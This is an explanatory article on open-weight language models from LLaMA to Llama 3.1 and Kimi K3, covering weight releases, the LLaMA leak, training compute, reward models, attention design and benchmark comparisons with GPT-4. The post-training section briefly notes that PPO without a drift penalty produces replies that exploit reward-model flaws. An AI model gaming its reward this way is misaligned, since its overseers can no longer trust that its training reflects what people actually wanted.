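# Open-weight models and the race to match GPT-4: Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3

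## Model weights and the releases from LLaMA to Llama 3

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and outsiders can use it only as a service. In 2023 and 2024, Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Mistral AI, a start-up in Paris, published a series of open-weight language models. They were trying to match GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023 and kept closed. On 23 July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B and presented it as a rival to the best closed models then on sale.

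### What the weights are

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To write a reply, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text until the reply is complete. Each prediction is a long calculation that multiplies numbers standing for the tokens by other numbers, called weights. Engineers also call the weights parameters and count them in billions, hence the B in a name like "405B". The weights are stored in ordinary files. Mistral published a model called Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, and the software developer Simon Willison's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) put the download at 87 gigabytes, small enough for a portable drive.

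Training sets the values of the weights. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides it into two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a trillion tokens or more, the result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. In an example from Bergmann's *What is Llama 2?*, an explainer on IBM's website, a base model given the words "teach me to bake cookies" might continue with "for a holiday party".

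Post-training turns the base model into one people can talk to. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case prompts paired with good replies. Preference training comes next. People pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer uses the second model's scores to adjust the language model again. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and use it to train refusals as well as helpfulness.

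Once a model's weights are public, it matters a good deal how much of its ability comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, which suggests that the knowledge is already in the base weights. But exam questions are a narrow test, and Meta (2024) credited preference training with large gains in reasoning and coding for Llama 3. Meta explained that a model sometimes produces the right reasoning for a question it struggles with but cannot select it, and that training on preference rankings teaches it to do so. The two findings are consistent if post-training mostly makes existing ability easier to access.

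Comparisons between models rely largely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. MMLU, one of the most common, has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

### Serving a model and publishing it

A developer that serves a model keeps the weights and sells access, usually through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends text to the developer's computers and receives the model's reply. Because every request goes through these computers, the developer can log and filter requests, close an abuser's account, swap in a corrected model, raise the price or end the service.

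Publishing the weights gives up all of that. People who download a model can run it without sending their text to anyone and fine-tune it for purposes its developer would not have approved. Nobody can remotely patch or recall their copy. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley made this point to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a US Senate letter (2023). They argued that, at least at that stage of the technology, a company with central control could respond better to abuse, while an open model "will always be available to bad actors".

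Honest users also benefit from this permanence. Mistral retired Mixtral 8x7B from its own service on 30 March 2025 and pointed customers to a newer model, but Mistral AI's documentation page *Mixtral 8x7B* still links to the weights. Businesses that had downloaded the files could carry on as before, while those that rented the model from Mistral had to find another model or another host.

Releasing a model's weights also gives others the result of pretraining, the most expensive part of the work. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLAMA 2* that pretraining the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, took 184,320 hours of processor time on specialised chips. According to Bergmann, Stanford University researchers spent $600 on computing to turn a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta's first generation into Alpaca, which follows instructions. Developers usually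 keep the training text, though. Meta published Llama 2's weights and some starting code without identifying its specific data sources, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it.

### LLaMA and GPT-4

Meta announced LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI, on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the company would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a noncommercial licence. Outsiders had not previously been able to get the weights of a model this capable for its size. *LLaMA* (Azhar, Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks. A university group without a data centre could hope to study a model of that size.

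Meta's vetting limited access to LLaMA for about a week. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted the model on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another without a central server. It was the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had until then offered their newest models only through consumer products or an API. Meta did not deny the leak, defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and began sending takedown requests. One copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline. Such requests can get copies removed from websites, but not from the disks of people who have already downloaded them.

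The leak started a debate that has continued ever since. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, wrote in Fortune magazine that supporters of open research wanted people outside the companies to be able to find a model's flaws, while critics expected malicious users to benefit more. In their letter that June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that open access can help researchers find and fix weaknesses, but they asked what risk assessment Meta had done, how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API instead. They also reported that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, refused to write a note in the voice of someone's son begging for money, while LLaMA wrote it.

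Part of that difference arose because LLaMA was a base model, without the preference training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. The senators' stronger point was that Meta could not fix this after the release. The Stanford team took down its Alpaca chatbot soon after launch because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. The team could do this because it hosted the chatbot, whereas nobody could take down LLaMA.

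OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eleven days after the leak, and was less open about it than Meta had been about LLaMA. The technical report gives the model's exam results at length but omits its size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Businesses could use the model through the API. Fortune (2023) reported that some observers complained about the missing details, including the number of parameters. Other developers spent the next sixteen months trying to match GPT-4 and could only guess how it had been built.

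### The choice before July 2023

In the spring of 2023, a company that wanted to build a product on a language model could pay for a closed service such as OpenAI's or run an open-weight model itself. The closed services offered the best models available, but the seller could change the terms. Open-weight models gave much weaker results. LLaMA's licence forbade commercial use, so a business could not lawfully use even the leaked weights, and the remaining options were models such as Falcon and MPT.

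Open models were far behind GPT-4 on MMLU, where it scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, scored 70.0%. Even the largest LLaMA scored only 63.4%, while the 40-billion-parameter Falcon scored 55.4% and the 30-billion-parameter MPT 46.9%. The small Falcon scored 26.2%, hardly better than chance. The open models' scores come from Meta, which was about to release a competitor to them. But for Falcon and MPT, Touvron and colleagues used the higher of their own measurement and any published score, so the figures probably don't understate those models' performance.

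Touvron and colleagues wrote that some open base models matched older closed base models such as GPT-3, but that none could replace finished products like ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Anthropic's Claude. The companies behind those products had put them through heavy post-training, which takes computing power and a great deal of paid human judgement, and they seldom published their methods. A developer who downloaded a base model would have had to do the post-training alone.

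### From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and, unlike the first LLaMA, for commercial use with some conditions. Meta (2023) reported that it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA by then. Alongside the base models, Meta published chat versions already trained with fine-tuning and preference data, and a long account of how it had trained them. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, became the preferred partner and offered Llama 2 on its Azure cloud from the first day. According to VentureBeat, firms that had been considering paid services now had a free alternative, though they still had to pay for the machines to run it. Meta's researchers acknowledged that a large gap remained between Llama 2 and GPT-4.

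Meta published Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because the team had not had time for enough red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Delaying release until testing is done is one of the few precautions a publisher fully controls, because it happens before anyone can download the model.

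Mistral placed fewer restrictions on its users than Meta did. The company was six months old when it released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023. Its founders came from Meta and Google's DeepMind, and it had raised $118 million in its first funding round, according to VentureBeat. The main novelty was the licence, Apache 2.0, which is a standard licence for open-source software. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) told users they could use the model "without restrictions", whereas Meta had attached an acceptable use policy that listed forbidden uses. Mistral also released a chat version, fine-tuned on public data as a quick demonstration, and said that this version had no moderation mechanism.

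Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B on 8 December 2023 by posting a torrent link on Twitter without explanation. LLaMA's weights had leaked by torrent nine months earlier, but Mistral used the method deliberately, partly as a marketing stunt. Three days later, Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) described the model as a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of its weights for each token and so needs less computation than its size suggests. The company again chose the Apache licence, and it warned that without a suitable prompt or further training the chat version would follow whatever instructions it received.

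That month Mistral also began to sell access to its models. Willison noted that Mixtral was listed as "mistral-small" and Mistral 7B as "mistral-tiny", while the best model on offer, "mistral-medium", was closed. On 26 February 2024 Mistral launched its new flagship, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. Customers could use it through Mistral's own platform or through Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft invested $16.3 million in Mistral as part of the arrangement, according to *Mistral AI Extends Its Portfolio*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) also invited those with sensitive uses to ask about running its models on their own systems, with access to the weights. Sharing weights with particular customers under contract would not make a model open-weight, because the term means that anyone may have them.

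On 18 April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and this time it said it was aiming for open models "on par with the best proprietary models available today". It also put Llama 3 into Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so outside developers could download the technology behind one of the company's main consumer products. Meta released separate programs, such as Llama Guard 2, for checking prompts and replies. It recommended that developers filter both but left the choice to them. The announcement ended with early test results from a model of more than 400 billion parameters, which was still in training and came out about three months later.

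That model was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024 along with improved versions of the two smaller ones. Meta called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model", and Willison agreed in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, writing that the published benchmarks put it in the class of GPT-4 or above. It was far too large for a home computer, and to fit it on a single server Meta had to quantise it, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. Willison was just as pleased with the smaller models, which he expected people to run on their own hardware, and with a change in the licence that let developers use the output of Meta's models to improve other models. He observed that researchers had mostly been ignoring the earlier ban, but the change meant that a developer who could not afford to run the 405-billion-parameter model every day could lawfully use it to train a smaller one.

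## How Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 were built

Meta and Mistral built these models on the transformer, the design behind nearly every large language model. A transformer is a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter models, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. The feed-forward part then transforms each token separately, and it holds most of the weights. The two companies' designs have a lot in common, and Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril worked on both the Llama 2 and the Mistral 7B papers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes Llama 3's gains mainly to better data and more training, with few changes to the architecture. Mistral changed the architecture more, mostly to make its models cheaper to run.

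### Small models and long training

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

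Until 2022, developers used most of their growing computing power to make models larger. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues tested this practice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Arthur Mensch, one of the paper's lead authors, went on to co-found Mistral.

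The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest error out of a fixed training budget. The rule leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for every token, so a model half the size needs about half as much compute per token. Meta's researchers designed the first LLaMA on this reasoning. They argued in the LLaMA paper that a large model may take the least compute to train to a given quality, but a smaller one trained for longer will eventually use less overall.

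Meta took the idea much further with Llama 3 8B. Meta estimated that a model of that size would need about 200 billion training tokens under the Chinchilla rule. It trained the model on about 15 trillion, and the model was still improving at the end. Training Llama 3 8B took more computation than training Chinchilla, though the model has about a ninth as many parameters. A developer following the Chinchilla rule would have used the same computation to train a model with roughly 77 billion parameters. The last column of the table uses the formula above.

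| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 140 | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
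| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a 16-billion-parameter model could match Llama 3 8B with half the training computation. The 8-billion model would have taken 3.6 × 10²³ more operations to train but would use 1.6 × 10¹⁰ fewer on every token, so its total computation would be lower after about 22 trillion tokens of use. Only a heavily used model processes that many tokens, but a developer can also go past the Chinchilla point by less than Meta did. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated that a developer expecting about a billion requests should already choose a smaller model and train it for longer. They also trained 47 models and found that quality was still rising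 at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, although formulas based on ordinary ratios overestimated how much the additional text would help.

The publisher of an open-weight model pays for the long training, and everyone who downloads the model shares the resulting savings. Meta had its own reason to accept this, since it was also running Llama 3 for the users of its apps.

### Llama 2: comparisons and reward models

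Touvron and colleagues kept most of the first LLaMA's design for Llama 2. They trained every size on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, 40% more than before, and the error was still falling when they stopped. They gave extra weight to the most factual sources and doubled the context length, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, to 4,096 tokens.

Other organisations had published millions of example prompts and replies for fine-tuning, but the team found many of them poor. It set them aside and got better results from a much smaller set that it commissioned itself, stopping at 27,540 examples. By then the model's own replies were often as good as the ones people wrote, so the team decided to spend more of its annotation effort on having people compare the model's replies.

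For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, received two replies from different versions of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. Some annotators judged helpfulness, while others judged safety and wrote prompts meant to provoke a harmful reply. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in all.

The team used these comparisons to train reward models. A reward model is a copy of the chat model with a new final stage, which outputs a score for a whole reply instead of predicting the next token. For each comparison, training reduces this quantity:

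−log σ(score of the chosen reply − score of the rejected reply − m)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and m is a margin that increases with the difference the annotator saw between the two replies. The quantity is close to zero only if the chosen reply scores well above the rejected one.

Helpfulness and safety can conflict, since detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked for them. Meta therefore trained a separate reward model for each. On safety comparisons, the safety model matched annotators' choices 94% of the time when they had called one reply significantly better, but only 55% of the time, barely above chance, when they had seen almost no difference. During training, Meta used the safety score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for any reply whose safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for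 everything else. At that threshold, the safety model caught 55% of the unsafe replies in a test set, and 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe.

Meta first used the scores for rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several replies to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the best one. Meta did this only with the 70-billion-parameter model, then trained the smaller models on the larger model's best replies. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

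For the last versions, Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, the model writes one reply to each prompt, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely before the next batch. A penalty is subtracted from the score when the model's behaviour drifts too far from where it started. Without the penalty, training can produce replies that exploit flaws in the reward model and that people dislike.

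Meta had to keep updating the reward models, because their accuracy falls once the chat model's replies stop resembling the ones they were trained on. It gathered new comparisons every week and trained five versions of the chat model. The third version got worse at writing rhyming poems, and the team corrected this by adding the best replies from earlier versions to the training data.

### Mistral 7B: a smaller memory for long texts

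Mistral's main changes were to attention. In each layer, 32 attention heads work in parallel. Each head calculates a list of numbers, called a query, from the current token and compares it with another list, called a key, for every earlier token. The better the match, the more the head takes from that token's value, a third list that carries the information. Keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the computer stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them for each new token. On long texts, this cache can take up more memory than the weights.

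In the first LLaMA, every head has its own keys and values. In Mistral 7B, each group of four heads shares one set, which leaves 8 key-value heads per layer. Engineers call this grouped-query attention, and Meta had already used it in Llama 2 70B but not in the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes, so one token adds this much to the cache:

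2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB

With 32 key-value heads, as in LLaMA 7B, the cache takes 512 KiB per token. A text of 8,192 tokens therefore needs a 1 GiB cache in Mistral 7B, but would need 4 GiB with LLaMA's 32 heads. Using fewer key-value heads also saves about 0.8 billion weights. Mistral 7B's wider feed-forward part adds more than that, with 5.6 billion weights compared with 4.3 billion in LLaMA 7B, according to Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*.

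Mistral also used sliding-window attention, which restricts each layer to the latest 4,096 tokens and so limits the size of the cache. When the 4,097th token arrives, its key and value overwrite those of the first, the next token's overwrite those of the second, and so on. At 128 KiB per token, this rolling cache stops growing at 512 MiB.

Mistral AI argued that information from beyond the window could still reach a token. At each layer, a token draws on the previous layer's output for the 4,096 tokens before it, and that output already contains information from earlier tokens. Over 32 layers, the theoretical reach is about 131,000 tokens. The company reported that on texts of 32,000 tokens the rolling cache cut memory use to an eighth without reducing quality.

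Kannekanti and colleagues tested how far back the model could retrieve details by hiding a five-digit number in repetitive filler text and asking for it at the end. Mistral 7B produced the number in all 72 trials where it was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it was at least 4,098 tokens away. They then switched the window off without changing the weights. The model now found the number anywhere in texts of about 8,000 tokens, the length Mistral had listed for it, but on texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens it produced gibberish even when the number was close to the end. The window thus kept the model usable on very long texts, but the model lost exact details from further back. Finding one number in filler is an artificial task, and summaries might be less affected. Still, Mistral dropped the window in version 0.2 of the model and raised the context length to 32,000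 tokens.

Mistral 7B beat Llama 2 13B on the benchmarks Mistral ran, most likely because it was trained for longer on better text. Sharing keys and limiting the attention window save memory and time, but they do not explain the higher scores. Outsiders cannot check whether training was the reason, because Mistral published neither the sources nor the amount of its training data. Mistral estimated that the model matched a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning, but only one 1.9 times its size on factual knowledge. The company thought the small number of parameters probably limited how many facts the model could store.

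### Mixtral: eight experts, two at a time

Mixtral 8x7B has Mistral 7B's dimensions, but each layer has eight feed-forward parts, called experts, where Mistral 7B has one. When a token reaches the layer, a small router calculates a score for each expert and keeps the two highest. It converts those two scores into shares that add up to 1, and only those two experts run. If the router gives expert 3 a share of 0.7 and expert 6 a share of 0.3, the layer's output for a token x is:

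0.7 × E₃(x) + 0.3 × E₆(x)

Every layer has its own router and its own eight experts, so a token can take a different pair at each step.

Mixtral 8x7B has fewer than 8 × 7 = 56 billion parameters because only the feed-forward part exists eight times. In Mistral 7B, that part has 5.64 billion weights and everything else has about 1.6 billion, so eight feed-forward parts plus one copy of everything else come to 46.7 billion. At 2 bytes each, these weights fill 87 GiB, which matches the size of the download that Mistral posted as a torrent. Mixtral processes any one token with only two feed-forward parts plus everything else, which gives it 12.9 billion active parameters.

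Mistral AI emphasised that Mixtral matched or beat Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks with a fifth of the active parameters. That is a fair comparison of computation per token, which depends on the number of active parameters. But the router may pick any expert for the next token, so all 47 billion weights have to be in memory, only about a third fewer than for Llama 2 70B. Routing also adds some work, and Mistral AI noted that the design suits servers that process many requests together.

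Mistral AI checked whether Mixtral's experts specialized in subjects such as medicine or law. The routers distributed tokens in much the same way for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts. The patterns that did appear had more to do with syntax. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did the spaces that indent lines of code. So nobody can make a small medical model by keeping Mixtral's medical experts and deleting the rest.

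To make the chat version, Mistral fine-tuned the model on instructions and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses the same kind of comparisons as Meta's method for Llama 2 but trains the language model on them directly, without a reward model, to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

### Llama 3: a dense model on a very large budget

Meta chose a dense design for its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, instead of a mixture of experts because it wanted training to be as stable as possible. In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token. The model has 126 layers with 128 attention heads each, and Meta used grouped-query attention to cut the key-value heads to 8 per layer. By the same calculation as for Mistral 7B, each token adds 504 KiB to the cache, slightly less than in the first LLaMA 7B, although the model is nearly 60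 times as large.

For Llama 3 405B, the training formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which agrees with the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and is about 45 times the total for Llama 2 70B. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing roughly 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the work would take 67 days without interruption. During one 54-day period, however, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, nearly eight times a day, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A single failed chip could force a restart of the whole job, which helps explain why Meta did not want a more complicated model.

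Meta chose the size of the largest Llama 3 model by experiment. It trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets of up to 10²² operations, found the best size for each budget and extrapolated to a budget almost 4,000 times larger. The extrapolation gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla figure, so the best ratio evidently varies with the data and the budget. The experiments also showed that on large budgets, small departures from the optimal size make little difference to performance, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

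About half of Llama 3's training text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was code and 8% was in languages other than English. To filter web pages, Meta used Llama 2 to label a sample, then trained faster models to predict those labels. A larger vocabulary raised the average length of an English token from 3.17 characters in Llama 2 to 3.94, so a trillion tokens held about a quarter more English text.

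Meta trained Llama 3 mostly on passages of up to 8,192 tokens, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. It then extended the context to 128,000 tokens in six steps, using about 800 billion training tokens. At the end, it reduced the size of the weight adjustments to zero while increasing the share of the highest-quality text.

Post-training took six rounds. In each one, Meta collected new comparisons, trained a reward model on them and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 replies to each prompt. It then fine-tuned the language model on the selected replies and other examples, and finally applied DPO. In April 2024 Meta had also listed PPO among its methods for the first Llama 3 models, but in its July paper it reported that DPO needed less computation for large models and worked better, especially for following instructions. For Llama 2, Meta had relied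 on a few tens of thousands of commissioned examples, whereas most of Llama 3's post-training data came from models. This data needed a good deal of automatic filtering to remove problems such as the excess emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in early batches.

Meta used the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to improve the 8B and 70B models during post-training.

### The largest open models of 2026

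Developers of the largest open-weight models have since followed Mixtral's design more than Llama 3.1 405B's. On 17 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it called the world's largest open-weight system, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Kimi's technical blog gives a context length of a million tokens and describes a new form of attention. Within days Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters.

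Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses about 16 of them for each token, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. Each token uses about 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, compared with 28% in Mixtral. Kimi K3 therefore needs about a quarter as much computation per token as Llama 3.1 405B, but its weights take up nearly seven times as much space, 5.56 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained the model on, so outsiders cannot calculate its training computation, though they can for Llama 3.

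## What it means to match GPT-4

A model can match GPT-4 by scoring as well on benchmarks, writing replies that people like as much, or being as useful for real work. These do not always go together. Most benchmark questions have a short answer that a program can check, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model explains things. People who compare two replies respond to tone and layout as well as content, and they can miss errors. A model that answers single questions well may still fail at a job with many steps.

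GPT-4 also kept improving after its release in March 2023. OpenAI released new versions in June and November 2023 and in January and April 2024, followed by GPT-4o in May 2024. HumanEval, a common benchmark, has 164 short Python programming problems and is scored by running the model's code. The original GPT-4 solved 67.0% of them. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of benchmark results, lists 86.6% for the January 2024 version and 88.2% for the April one. A model is GPT-4-class if it is roughly as capable as the original March 2023 version on a stated set of tests.

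### Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

Meta compared the largest Llama 2 base model's scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | 56.8% | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | 29.9% | 48.1% | 67.0% |

Llama 2 matched GPT-3.5 on academic knowledge and school mathematics, but solved fewer than two thirds as many programming problems. It was far behind GPT-4 on all three.

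Touvron and colleagues also had people compare the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5). The roughly 4,200 prompts covered factual questions, writing, help with language, recommendations and dialogue, and more than half were conversations with several turns. Three annotators saw each pair of replies in random order and rated which was better on a seven-point scale. Llama 2 won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. With a margin of error of one or two percentage points, the two models were about equal on these prompts.

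The prompts included no coding and, according to the team, no reasoning, so the comparison left out the area where Llama 2's benchmark scores were weakest. Annotators judged only the last reply in each conversation, and they often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across the team's comparisons, with close ones such as this at the lower end.

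The result also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation. Meta gave ChatGPT the one it had written for Llama 2, which asks for helpful, safe and honest answers. When Meta repeated the test without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2's share of wins rose from 36% to 44% overall, and to nearly 49% on single questions. On some factual questions, both models were right and the annotators preferred Llama 2's answer for its style.

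Meta had good evidence that people liked Llama 2's replies about as much as GPT-3.5's for everyday, non-technical requests. Outside the company, the newsletter Interconnects judged the chat models to be as good as ChatGPT, while *Llama We Doing This Again*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called Llama 2 the best open model but well behind the closed ones. Both can be right, since the closed models by then included GPT-4, and Meta reported no human comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4.

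### Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B

Mistral made a smaller claim, that its 7-billion-parameter model beat Llama 2 13B. It tested both models with its own software. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 52.2% and Llama 2 13B scored 34.3%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the scores were 47.5% and 35.4%. On TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of facts, they were nearly equal at 69.9% and 69.6%.

Mistral AI estimated that Mistral 7B matched a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning and MMLU. It plotted the scores of the three released Llama 2 models against their parameter counts and found the size at which the curve reached Mistral 7B's score. Meta had held back the 34-billion version, so the curve had no point between 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the result depends on how one draws the line between them. Meta's own figures support the estimate, however. Llama 2 scored 54.8% on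 MMLU at 13 billion parameters and 62.6% at 34 billion, so Mistral 7B's 60.1% would fall at about 25 billion.

The advantage was smaller when people compared chat versions. By 6 October 2023, visitors to a public website that showed them two anonymous replies had chosen Mistral 7B's 5,020 times (55%) and Llama 2 13B's 4,143 times. Visitors to such sites are self-selected, and nobody checks the reasons for their choices. On Chatbot Arena, a larger site of the same kind, Mistral 7B's rating was 19 points higher than Llama 2 13B's on the scale used for chess players, which corresponds to winning about 53% of the time.

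Mistral 7B beat a model nearly twice its size, but it did not match GPT-4 or even GPT-3.5. Mistral did not compare it with GPT-4. Meta later included the chat version in a table with OpenAI's models, where it scored 61.1% on MMLU, against 70.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 85.1% for GPT-4.

### Llama 3.1 405B and the closed models of 2024

Meta compared Llama 3.1 405B with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the January 2024 version of GPT-4. Two of the harder benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition math problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine.

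| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five solved examples | 87.3% | 85.1% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| GSM8K | 96.8% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| MATH | 73.8% | 64.5% | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| GPQA | 51.1% | 41.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |

Llama scored higher than GPT-4 in 14 of the 16 results in Meta's main table and tied in one. It scored higher than GPT-4o in nine and lower in seven. Many of these differences are too small to mean anything. HumanEval has so few problems that Llama's score has a margin of error of 4.8 points, twice its lead over GPT-4. The leads on MATH and GPQA are larger. Results on exams written for people were mixed. Llama scored 81.1% on the American law school admission test, slightly above GPT-4o and Claude, but 74.8% on the reading part of the SAT, where GPT-4o scored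 82.1% and Claude 85.1%.

For the human comparison, Meta wrote about 7,000 prompts and withheld them from the teams that trained the models. It rated 60% of the prompts hard. Annotators again used a seven-point scale, but a reply won only if they rated it "better" or "much better". Llama and GPT-4 were about even on nearly every kind of prompt, though Llama won on longer conversations about reasoning and code, and GPT-4 won in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. In English, Llama was level with GPT-4o and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it lost to Claude on coding and reasoning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that tone, structure and length strongly influenced the ratings, so Llama's success in English may partly reflect style.

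Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 on benchmarks and preference, and came close to the two stronger models. The match with GPT-4 is less clear in detail, because the result depends on the version of GPT-4 and how the questions are asked.

### One benchmark, four verdicts

MMLU alone can show Llama 3.1 405B ahead of OpenAI's models or behind them.

| Llama 3.1 405B | OpenAI's model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
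| Base model: 85.2% | Original GPT-4: 86.4% | GPT-4 by 1.2 points |
| Chat model, five solved examples: 87.3% | GPT-4 of January 2024, same method: 85.1% | Llama by 2.2 points |
| Chat model, reasoning before the answer: 88.6% | GPT-4o with ChatGPT's system prompt: 88.7% | GPT-4o by 0.1 points |
| Chat model, reasoning before the answer: 88.6% | GPT-4o with a one-sentence system prompt: 87.2% | Llama by 1.4 points |

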